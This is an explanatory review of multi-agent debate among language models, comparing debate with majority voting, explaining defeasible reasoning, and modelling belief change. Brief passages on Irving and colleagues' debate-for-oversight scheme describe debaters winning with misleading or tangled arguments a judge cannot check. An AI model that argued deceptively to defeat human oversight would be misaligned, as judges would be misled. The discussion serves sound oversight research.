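# Multi-agent debate between language models on defeasible questions: voting, belief change and confidence

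## What is debate between language models, and what makes a question defeasible?

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again over one or more rounds. An agent is one running copy of a language model together with its instructions. Researchers took up the procedure in 2023 to get more accurate answers from models without retraining them. They tested it mostly on questions with an answer key, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice exams, and later experiments cast doubt on how much the discussion itself improves answers to such questions. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, accept those doubts and argue that debate's real value is on questions where better reasoning can in principle defeat any position. Whether they are right depends partly on what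 "debate" and "defeasible" mean, and writers use both words in more than one sense.

### The basic procedure

The version for language models comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. One of its examples is a word problem about the number of gems in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so the right answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. Two agents worked on it as follows.

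1. Each agent answered alone. One set up the wrong equation and reached 225 by trial and error. The other got 595.
2. A program copied the responses, working included, into each agent's next prompt, with a request for an updated answer.
3. Each agent answered again. The mistaken agent took over the correct number of rubies, 140, but wrongly subtracted 35 when it worked out the emeralds, and arrived at 560. The other stayed at 595. After one more exchange both gave 595.
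4. The last answers became the result. When agents still disagree at this point, a majority vote usually decides.

A vote on the independent answers would have tied at one each. In another example from Du and colleagues, three agents gave three different answers to a puzzle about a cube, only one of them right, and after a single exchange all three gave the right one. They also found cases in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one, which no vote on the opening answers could have achieved. These cases show that debate can correct wrong answers, but not how often it does so or how often an agent switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

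*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the procedure in general form, with N agents and T rounds. Before the first round, each agent randomly samples an answer to the question. In each round, all agents simultaneously produce new answers after receiving the question and the previous answers of the agents they can observe, including their own. In some designs every agent observes all the others. In others, each agent observes only a few neighbors, or a central agent merges the responses. After round T, a vote selects the most frequent answer. If T is zero, the agents exchange no answers and the procedure is a plain majority vote, so voting is a special case of debate and the natural baseline for it.

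Du and colleagues did compare debate with majority voting on some of their tasks, mainly using three copies of a ChatGPT-based model and two rounds of debate. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On grade-school word problems the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, but the margins of error for voting and debate (nearly four points either way) overlap. For biographies of computer scientists and for exam questions, they reported gains of seven to eight points over a single agent but gave no figure for voting. These results come from a 2023 chatbot and are now of historical interest. An incidental observation has aged better. The agents were rather agreeable, and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

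### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had already used the name "debate" for a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge who reads the exchange picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Each agent is trained to maximize its chance of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat that claim as an empirical matter to be tested in each setting.

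In their clearest example, one debater, Alice, states exactly how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts is false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge can therefore catch a false total without being able to count the primes itself.

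Ordinary arguments do not always divide neatly into parts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020, in which a debater with the wrong answer can build an argument so long and tangled that the debater with the right answer has no short rebuttal.

The two forms of debate treat a change of answer in opposite ways. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had instead dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii, she would have lost, because a debater who switches concedes that the opponent's point was good enough. The procedure of Du and colleagues is meant to get models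 to switch to better answers.

The two kinds of debate also have different measures of success. Du and colleagues counted how often the agents' own final answer was right. Experiments on judged debate, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, count how often the judge is right. A judged debate can therefore succeed without changing either debater's answer, provided the judge has learned something. If agents who swap answers become no more accurate on average, that is not evidence against judged debate. Nor is a judge's improvement after hearing two advocates evidence that the advocates would improve by listening to each other.

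Most evidence about debaters' confidence comes from adversarial debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models argue for or against six policy motions, on sides assigned in advance, and had each debater privately report how likely it was to win. Confidence might behave differently in agents that may change their answers, because they have no fixed side to argue for.

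### Defeasible reasoning and its two kinds of defeater

The modern idea of defeasibility comes from the philosophy of law. In 1949 H. L. A. Hart pointed out that an agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and yet fail to be one, because some exceptional circumstance defeats the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines reasoning as defeasible when the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. The premises support the conclusion, but they could all be true and the conclusion false.

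The philosopher John Pollock developed a formal theory of defeasible reasoning. His first paper on it came out in 1987, according to Prakken and Horty in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. In a later restatement, *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock gives a simple test. An argument is defeasible if a person can rationally give up its conclusion while keeping all its premises, which is impossible with a deductive argument. For example, a person who has seen many swans, all of them white, has reason to think that all swans are white. Seeing a black swan in Australia refutes that conclusion, even though all the earlier observations are still true. Logicians call such inference nonmonotonic, meaning that extra premises can take a conclusion away, which never happens in deduction.

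Pollock distinguished two ways a conclusion can be defeated. For example, you are in a windowless room, and Jones, whom you regard as reliable, tells you that it is raining. This is a good reason to believe that it is. If Smith, whom you regard as equally reliable, then tells you that it is not raining, Smith's report is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. If you instead learn that Jones has spent the morning in the basement and was guessing, you have an undercutting defeater. Jones's report no longer supports the conclusion that it is raining, but you have gained no reason to believe that it is dry.

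When Jones reports rain and Smith simply denies it, Pollock holds that you should believe neither. If you then discover that Smith was guessing, you again have reason to believe it rained. Whether to accept a conclusion therefore depends on how all the arguments bear on one another, not on how many there are for and against. Suppose ten people report rain, but all of them heard it from Jones. If Jones turns out to be unreliable, all ten reports are undermined. Debate is more appealing than voting in theory because a vote would count ten reports, while an exchange of reasons could reveal that they rest on one bad inference. Only experiments can show whether language models actually do this for one another.

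### Four kinds of question

Giovannelli and Kent describe defeasible domains as those where "no ground-truth answer exists" and where better reasoning can in principle defeat every position. Ground truth is an accepted correct answer against which to score a response. The second condition can hold without the first, since some defeasible questions have a ground truth.

Prakken and Horty work through the standard example of Tweety in Pollock's system. Tweety looks like a penguin. Penguins are birds, and most birds fly, so there is an argument that Tweety flies. An ornithologist reports that most penguins cannot fly, so there is also an argument that Tweety does not. The two arguments rebut each other. The report also undercuts the step from birds in general to Tweety, because penguins are a special class of birds with separate evidence about whether they fly. Nothing in the example attacks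 this undercutter, so the argument that Tweety flies is defeated. That argument was the only one attacking the argument that Tweety does not fly, so the system concludes that Tweety does not fly. Although every step was open to defeat, anyone who accepts Pollock's rules could write an answer key for many puzzles of this type.

Other questions, such as those about the future, have factual answers that nobody knows yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts all prediction as defeasible, since a forecaster has to presume that no unknown factor will interfere, but the forecast eventually proves right or wrong. An open conjecture in mathematics also lacks a known answer, but a valid proof of it would be deductive, so later information could not defeat it. A question can therefore lack an answer key even when the reasoning that would settle it is not defeasible.

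Other questions are contested on values. One of the topics that Giovannelli and Kent gave their agents was whether it is ethical to genetically modify future generations. Two people could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about the answer, because one weighs consequences and the other duties. A defeater can still weaken an argument on such a question, as when an argument depends on the safety of a technique that turns out to cause harm. But no defeater supplies a standard that both people must accept. Another of their topics, whether free will exists, is harder to classify, since many philosophers think that there is a fact of the matter but that nobody has established it.

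Last, some questions have several good answers. A traveler who would be equally happy in Alaska and Bali, for example, has no single best destination. Irving and colleagues ruled out such ties by assuming that their judge could rank any two vacation destinations, in which case a best one exists and perfect debaters will find it. Voting is poorly suited to questions with several good answers because it discards a good answer for being less common.

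"Defeasible" describes how reasons support a conclusion, while "without ground truth" describes whether anyone can mark the conclusion right or wrong. Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including ones on professional medicine and commonsense reasoning. A physician who infers a disease from symptoms reasons defeasibly, even in an exam with an answer key. Another benchmark, HH-RLHF, consists of pairs of chatbot replies with a label for the one that people preferred, so its "correct" answers record human preference. Scored tests of debate have therefore already included defeasible reasoning. If debate has a special use that those tests did not detect, it must be on questions without an answer key, where it is also hardest to show that debate has helped.

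### Belief, stated confidence and calibration

Claims about how debate changes agents' beliefs should distinguish belief from stated confidence. An agent's *belief* in an answer, as Choi and colleagues model it, is the probability that the agent produces that answer, which implies nothing about inner conviction. If a program puts the treasure-chest question to one agent 20 times, starting afresh each time, and 14 of the responses give 595, the agent's belief in 595 is about 0.7. The agent's *stated confidence* is the figure it reports when the prompt asks how sure it is. This figure need not match its belief, so the same agent might report that it is 90% sure.

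*Calibration* is how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it is right over many cases. If an agent answers 100 varied questions with 90% confidence and gets about 90 right, it is well calibrated at that level. If it gets only 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Calibration can only be measured when each case has a known outcome, so it suits exam questions and forecasts but has no obvious meaning for a dispute about values.

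Prasad and Nguyen found a partial way around this. Their debaters placed private bets, from 0 to 100, on their own chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to 100. If both debaters bet 80, at least one of them is overconfident, and researchers can tell this without judging who argued better or whether the motion is true. However, the method doesn't identify which debater is overconfident, and it measures confidence in winning, which a debater may have even when defending a false position.

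Choi and colleagues found that, on questions with an answer key, a majority vote taken before any discussion accounts for most of the gain usually credited to debate. They also proved, for a simplified mathematical model of the agents, that exchanging answers does not change an agent's expected belief in the correct answer. Prasad and Nguyen found that debaters with assigned sides become more confident of winning as the debate goes on, even though they read their opponents' arguments.

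## How much of the gain comes from voting?

A vote on several independent answers is often more accurate than a single answer. Debate also collects several answers, so some of its advantage over a single agent would appear without any discussion. In most comparisons so far, discussion adds little or nothing beyond a vote on questions with an answer key. The exceptions are mainly debates between different models.

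### Why a majority can be more accurate than its members

Suppose five agents independently answer a question with two options, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which happens 68.3% of the time (34.6% for exactly three, 25.9% for four and 7.8% for five). With 101 such agents, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each agent instead has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time, and adding agents lowers that chance further.

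When there are more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any other answer. Suppose each agent picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A vote among five agents is then right about 51% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

These figures are for a single question. On a whole test, the gain from voting also depends on how the model's mistakes are spread across the questions. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each two-option question right, five votes raise its expected score to 68.3%. If it always gets the same 60% of the questions right and the rest wrong, voting changes nothing, because every copy makes the same mistakes.

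Choi and colleagues give a general version of the argument. Let K be the number of possible answers and N the number of agents, all drawing their answers independently from the same probabilities. Let Δ be the margin, meaning the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. Their Theorem 1 states that if N is greater than K/Δ², then

P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

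The proof compares each answer's share of the votes with the probability that an agent gives that answer. The vote can be wrong only if the differences add up to at least Δ, and a standard inequality limits how likely that is. As N grows, the guaranteed chance that the vote is right approaches 1, even if each agent is right much less than half the time.

The theorem does not cover small groups, however. With four options and a margin of 0.2, K/Δ² is 4/0.04, so the condition requires more than 100 agents. The guaranteed chance of a correct vote is below 0.01% for 101 agents, 63% for 400 and 99% for 1,000. Choi and colleagues used five agents in their main experiments. They also prove a bound for groups of any size N, provided each agent's chance p of being right is above one half. The vote then succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For five agents who are each right 60%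 of the time, this guarantees only a 9.5% chance of success, whereas the true chance is 68.3%. The theorems explain why more voters help, but experiments are needed to measure how much they help in practice.

### Debate against voting on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues ran debates between five copies of a small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks of 100 to 300 questions each. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, grade-school word problems (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and human preferences between chatbot replies. The debates lasted two, three or five rounds and were decentralized (every agent reads all the others), sparse (each reads only some) or centralized (one agent merges the responses).

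With Qwen, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best of the nine debate set-ups reached 73.8% and the vote reached 76.9%. With Llama, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The comparison favoured debate, because it used the best of nine set-ups, chosen after the fact, and because two rounds of debate among five agents take 15 responses, while the vote takes five.

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives Qwen's accuracy in percent. The debate figures are for the best set-up, which was decentralized with two rounds.

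| Task | Single agent | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| Sentence completion | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| Human preferences | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 |

The vote's lead comes entirely from the two mathematical tasks. On the other five, debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. This lead is small, amounting to three questions out of 272 in medicine and eight out of 300 in common sense. Debate's formal-logic score is also doubtful, because Choi and colleagues give it as 55.6% in one table and 52.4% in another, apparently for the same set-up. With the lower figure, debate averages 69.7% on the five tasks, still slightly ahead.

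Llama's results favor voting more broadly. The vote beat the best debate set-up (sparse, with two rounds) by 1.7 to 6 points on every task except human preferences.

Arithmetic is close to the ideal case for voting. A model that makes a mistake in a long calculation can arrive at many different wrong numbers, so wrong answers seldom agree. The medical questions have only four options, and a copy that picks the wrong one may well do so because of a gap in the model's knowledge that every other copy shares. This would explain why voting gained almost 18 points over a single agent in arithmetic and less than one in medicine.

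Choi and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on using small, identical agents. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate 94.0%, and the two tied at 86.7% on sentence completion. With three copies of GPT-4, voting led by a point in arithmetic (99.7% against 98.7%), debate led by less than a point in common sense, and they tied on sentence completion. The researchers also gave five copies of the 7B model different personas, such as mathematician, lawyer and doctor. Voting then scored higher on GSM8K (93.7% against 89.0%), but debate scored higher in medicine (84.2% against 82.4%). The medical result is the strongest for debate in the whole set, though the difference is only five questions.

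### When the scoring decides the winner

In the check on the larger model, a single copy of Qwen2.5-32B scored 75.7% on GSM8K, surprisingly lower than the 87.1% of the much smaller 7B model. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at mathematics. Scores also depend on whether a program finds the final answer in the model's text, and a correct solution counts as wrong if the program extracts the wrong number or none.

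Choi and colleagues found that the way they extracted answers determined whether debate or voting scored higher for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. With the extraction method of Du and colleagues, two-round debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told each agent to end its response with the final answer in curly brackets, as in their main experiments, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

The single agent scored 66.2% under the older method, so voting improved on it by less than a point. If the program had failed at random, voting would have removed many of the failures, just as it removes random slips in arithmetic. The small gain suggests that the program failed on the same questions for most of the agents. Debate could have avoided some of these failures if agents stated their answers more plainly after a round of discussion, though Choi and colleagues did not test this.

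Debate beat voting by 13 points in the arithmetic test of Du and colleagues. That lead is no longer strong evidence that discussion helps, because the GSM8K result shows that changing the parser can move voting's score by 27 points. The GSM8K result does not establish that bad parsing caused the lead, since Choi and colleagues did not rescore the original arithmetic responses.

### What should debate have to beat?

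In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of methods, running five published forms of debate on nine benchmarks with four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1). Debate usually did better than a single agent that simply gave an answer, which agrees with the earlier literature. With GPT-4o-mini, it did better in 34 of 45 comparisons.

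The more demanding baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a single agent to think step by step. None of the five debate methods significantly outperformed it in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and adding agents or rounds seldom helped. Self-consistency samples several step-by-step answers from one model and takes the most frequent, which is equivalent to a majority vote among independent copies of the model. It usually did better still. On the broad exam MMLU, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 80.7% with chain-of-thought prompting, 82.1% with self-consistency and 74.7% with the debate procedure of Du and colleagues.

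Differences in prompts explain part of this result. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the prompts for Du and colleagues' debate procedure did not include an instruction to think step by step. A single GPT-4o-mini without that instruction scored 65.3% on MMLU, and debate improved on that score by more than nine points. Adding the instruction improved debate too. Debate also beat self-consistency on some tasks, such as the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, where it scored 75.4% against 74.0%. The study does show that beating a single agent with a bare prompt is very weak evidence for the value of debate.

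*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) makes a different comparison that is easy to confuse with these. The agents always discussed the question, and the experiment varied how the group then decided. Under consensus rules, the discussion ended once enough agents agreed with a proposed solution. Under voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted on the candidate solutions. With Llama 3 8B, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on three reasoning tasks, and consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on three knowledge tasks.

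The larger of these two figures depends heavily on one weak model. On a set of murder mysteries, voting led by 26.4 points because the 8B model failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules. With the 70B model, consensus was 1.3 points ahead. Voting's advantage remained large only on a reading-comprehension test, at 13.5 points.

Two other results from Kaesberg and colleagues bear more directly on what discussion contributes. On a test of multi-step reasoning, accuracy tended to rise slightly as they added agents and to fall slightly as they added rounds before the vote. Accuracy also rose when they made the agents more independent, and so more like separate voters. In their standard procedure, one agent proposed a solution and the others often just polished it. Having every agent write its own draft first added 3.3 points on average. A version that also limited the agents' communication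 to seeing one another's solutions from the previous turn added 7.4 points.

### Do different models have more to tell each other?

Copies of one model have the same knowledge, so a debate between them may add little information. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried mixed debates, in which each response came at random from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. With this mixture, Du and colleagues' debate procedure averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when GPT-4o-mini debated copies of itself and 69.9% when Llama did. Zhang and colleagues concluded that mixing models improves debate.

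The improvement is real but looks larger than it is, because Zhang and colleagues mostly measure it against the average of the stronger and the weaker model. A user who has both models can use the better one. By their figures, GPT-4o-mini alone with step-by-step prompting averages 77.0% over the same nine benchmarks, slightly above the best mixed debate. They also did not report a plain vote over independent answers from the two models, which would show what the discussion added. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports similar tests with three agents drawn from a pool of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most mixed teams scored between the worst and the best single-model team.

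Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) defend debate most directly, in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*. They argue that debate has underperformed because of what the protocols reward. In competitive debate, each side tries to persuade a judge, so it benefits from misleading claims if they work. In consensus-seeking debate, agents try to agree, so they drop informative disagreements. They propose a collaborative version in which debaters are asked to supply evidence that the other has missed, accept the other's correct points, support claims with exact quotations and point out how their own claims might fail. A judge then reads the exchange and decides.

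They support this with a game theory model in which a judge starts with some evidence and updates on the debaters' messages. The messages can help only if they contain information about the answer that the judge lacks. Competitive debate always has an equilibrium, where neither debater gains by changing strategy, in which the judge learns nothing from the messages, so competition alone cannot guarantee an improvement. Seeking consensus discards part of the exchange, and losing information can never help a perfect judge.

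Chen and colleagues rank collaborative debate first, consensus-seeking debate second and competitive debate last. This ranking is weaker than it appears because it compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibria of the other two. They also define collaborative debaters as agents that aim to give the judge information about the right answer. Prompting a model to do this doesn't ensure that it will.

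The experiments are more persuasive. The main task was to decide whether a response by GPT-4 contained a mistake. Different models tended to miss different mistakes. If the correct model had prevailed whenever two disagreed, the pair would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member. Chen and colleagues scored the results with F2, which gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, collaborative debate scored 83.5, consensus-seeking debate 82.1, GPT-4o-mini alone 81.0 and competitive debate 62.1. When GPT-4o-mini was paired with a much weaker model, collaborative debate scored 79.4, lower than GPT-4o-mini alone.

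They also compared collaborative debate with voting at equal compute. Self-consistency with either model soon stopped improving, and a vote over repeated answers from both models leveled off at about 82, even with 28 calls. Collaborative debate did better with fewer calls. This is the clearest result in favor of discussion, because the vote had access to the same two models.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Collaborative debate with this pair scored 86.3 in a single run, but averaged 83.5 over ten runs at a setting that makes responses more random. The F2 measure also favors agents that readily raise alarms. On the task of checking mathematics problems, the single-run scores imply that the pair caught every mistake but more than a third of its alarms were false. On GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B already got about nine in ten questions right by voting, collaborative debate added nothing. On a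 set of 30 hard competition problems, it solved six and voting solved four, but it needed 16 calls per problem.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Debate takes a lot of compute because every agent writes several responses and reads those of the others. If the same compute could produce more votes, debate should have to outperform the larger vote. Studies from 2026 make this comparison in several ways.

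The simplest way to compare debate with voting is to give each the same number of responses. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models debated for three rounds, including their opening answers, and so produced nine responses. They beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on common-sense questions. But they had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers, which beat them by 2.3 points on the common-sense questions. Discussion did help in a separate test with mixed teams, where accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, and then stayed flat.

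*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate among open models beat voting slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanic and Fortuna, 2026) compares debate among copies of a model with agents that revised their own answers alone. On a harder version of GSM8K, the model Ministral-3-8B scored 24.7% with one attempt, 48.3% after revising alone and 20.7% after debate. Debate also used more than twice as many tokens (the words or parts of words that models read and write) as revising alone. This was debate's worst result in the study, but revising alone also matched or beat debate for all three models on a set of hard exam questions.

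In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) give each agent a fixed window of tokens, which has to hold the question, the other agents' messages and its own reasoning. For example, with a window of 2,000 tokens, a question of 200 and messages of 300 each, an independent voter has 1,800 tokens left for reasoning. An agent that reads messages from four others has 600, and each further agent would take away another 300.

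Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on four tasks, which gave 980 combinations of model, task, context window and group size. Voting was at least as accurate as debate in 93% of them. Statistical tests found voting significantly better in 57%, debate significantly better in 0.5% and no clear difference in the rest. The gap depended heavily on the size of the window. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, voting led by 42 points at 1,200 tokens, by less than one point at 6,000 and by no measurable amount at larger windows up to 32,000. The 93% result is therefore partly due to agents doing badly when they run out of space to reason. When the window was large enough, debate was about as accurate as voting, and the researchers found no reliable sign that reading another agent's message made an agent more capable.

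All these tests used fairly small models, most of which do not reason at length before answering. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) covers models that do: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions required several facts in sequence. Tran and Kiela gave a single agent the same limit on thinking tokens as a whole debate, in which two agents answered and criticized each other and a further call produced the final answer. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and debate 38.8%. The figures were 42.7% and 42.0% at 5,000 tokens, and 42.6% and 42.0% at 10,000.

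Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to the averages on the harder of the two question sets, where it scored 47.0% with debate at 5,000 tokens and 41.9% as a single agent. A prompt that encouraged the single agent to analyze the question at more length raised its score to 45.5%, closing most of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model with which Tran and Kiela tested debate, but newer models have since overtaken it. They also did not test majority voting. In their closest alternative, which averaged 41.1% at 5,000 tokens, several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer. How debate compares with voting for the leading models of late 2026 is still unknown.

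Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. Messages that an agent writes from a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text itself, so an ideal reader of the full text would gain nothing from them. Real models are not ideal readers, however, and when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the text with random words, agents working in sequence did better than a single agent. The argument also applies better to copies of one model than to different models, because another model may know something that is neither in the text nor known to the first.

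### What voting needs

The case for voting comes from questions with short, definite answers, because counting votes requires software to recognize when two agents have given the same answer. Zhang and colleagues left self-consistency out of their programming tests because two correct programs can look quite different. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping longer responses by similarity of meaning. Kaesberg and colleagues had agents read the candidate solutions and vote for one. This method works for any kind of answer, but the agents see one another's work before they vote.

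Neither approach is straightforward on a contested question. Suppose five agents consider whether it is ethical to genetically modify future generations. One approves of it to prevent fatal diseases, another only if the changes are reversible, and a third only once everyone can afford it. The other two oppose it, one because future people cannot consent and the other because the technique is not yet safe. A program could report a majority of three to two in favor. But the agent that objects on safety grounds might agree more with some of the supporters than with the other opponent, and no two agents set the same condition. Someone has to decide which of these differences matter before counting the votes, and that may be most of what the agents disagree about.

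Voting also needs agents that do not all make the same mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues measure this with ρ, the correlation between any two agents' correctness. A group of n agents is equivalent to only n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, five agents are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones, and no group, however large, is equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or five. The accuracy each agent needs also depends on whether wrong agents choose the same answer. If they all do, each agent must be right more than half the time for the vote to favor the right answer. If they spread evenly over three wrong answers, being right more than a quarter of the time is enough.

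On a contested question, copies of one model may well have the same moral outlook or overlook the same objection. Five copies might then agree only because they had the same training. Researchers estimate ρ by checking answers against a key, so without a key they cannot tell how much of the agreement is shared error. Condorcet's theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, and a dispute about values may not have one.

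Voting is weak on such questions, but debate may not be better. If every copy of a model overlooks an objection, they are unlikely to raise it in discussion. Debate can help only if some agent has a good reason that the others lack and they recognize it as good. This does happen on questions with an answer key. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the majorities that were wrong before discussion, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies.

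## Why might exchanging answers leave the expected belief unchanged?

Choi and colleagues use a mathematical model of debate to explain why voting does well. Agents in the model change their minds after reading one another's answers, but the changes toward the right answer and away from it balance out on average. The proof is sound, but how well it applies to real debates depends mainly on its assumption that an agent treats a peer's response as a single vote and ignores the reasons in it.

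### Belief as a set of counts

For a question with two options, an agent in the model has a count for each, say 3 for option 1, which is correct, and 2 for option 2, as if it had already seen five answers. Its belief in option 1 is that option's share of the total, 3/5 or 0.6. The counts are a mathematical device and need not correspond to anything inside a language model.

New answers move an agent's belief less when its total count is larger. Five more answers can move an agent with counts of 3 and 2 a long way from its belief of 0.6, but will hardly move an agent with counts of 300 and 200, which has the same belief.

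The agent answers in two random steps. It first draws a probability for each option from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. With counts of 3 and 2, the probability drawn for option 1 averages 0.6 but could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. With counts of 300 and 200, it is nearly always close to 0.6. The agent then picks an option using the probabilities it drew. Over both steps, its chance of choosing option 1 is exactly 0.6, so the calculations below can omit the first step.

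In an exchange, an agent adds one to an option's count for each agent it observes, including itself, that chose that option. If its counts are 3 and 2 and four out of five agents chose option 1, the counts become 7 and 3, and its belief in option 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.7. This update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, if the agent is estimating how often agents like itself choose each option.

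### One exchange, worked out

Suppose five identical agents start with counts of 3 and 2, and each observes all five answers. If k of the answers are right, the new counts are 3 + k and 7 − k, and every agent's new belief is (3 + k)/10. The table shows the probability of each value of k. The last column gives the chance that the majority is right if the five agents answer again with their new belief.

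| Right answers (k) | Chance of this | New belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |

The belief can end up anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. On average, though, three of the five answers are right, so the expected new belief is (3 + 3)/10, which is still 0.6.

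After the exchange, a majority vote is right 66.7% of the time, slightly less than the 68.3% for a vote on the first, independent answers. The 66.7% comes from multiplying the second column by the fourth in each row and adding the results (0.2 + 2.4 + 11.5 + 23.6 + 21.7 + 7.3). The exchange turns a right majority into a wrong one in 15.6% of debates and a wrong majority into a right one in 14.1%.

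The vote becomes less accurate because the agents have all read the same five answers and now share one shifted belief. If the first answers were bad, all five agents become less reliable together. The correlation between any two agents' answers is now 0.05, which makes the five agents equivalent to about 4.2 independent ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning from Self-Debate* that their upper bound on how often a vote goes wrong also depends on this effective number.

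### The proof, and Pólya's urn

Choi and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends the result to any counts and any number of options. An agent with a count of a for the correct answer and a total count of S has belief p = a/S in that answer. It observes the answers of n agents, including itself, and C of them are correct.

1. The exchange adds C to the correct answer's count and n to the total. The new belief is (a + C)/(S + n).
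2. Each observed agent answers correctly with a probability equal to its own belief. The expected value of C is therefore the sum of the observed agents' beliefs.
3. The theorem assumes that these beliefs average p, so their sum is np.
4. Since a = pS, the expected new belief is (pS + np)/(S + n) = p.

A random sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. Its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. Another example is a gambler's money over a series of fair bets. The gambler may win or lose a lot, but the expected change from each bet is zero.

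The proof does not depend on the answer being correct. The same four steps work for any wrong answer, so the expected belief in every option stays the same. In this model, which answer is correct affects the debate only through the first answers.

Choi and colleagues relate their result to Pólya's urn. Suppose an urn holds three white balls and two black ones. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color. The added ball has a 60% chance of being white, which matches white's current share, so white's expected share remains 60%. A debate among five agents is like drawing five times, putting the ball back after each draw, and only then adding one ball to match each draw.

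Belief in the urn eventually settles at a level that depends on chance, and the early exchanges affect that level most. In the example above, the first exchange typically moves belief by about 0.11, the second by 0.07 and the third by 0.05, because each new batch of five answers is a smaller part of the total.

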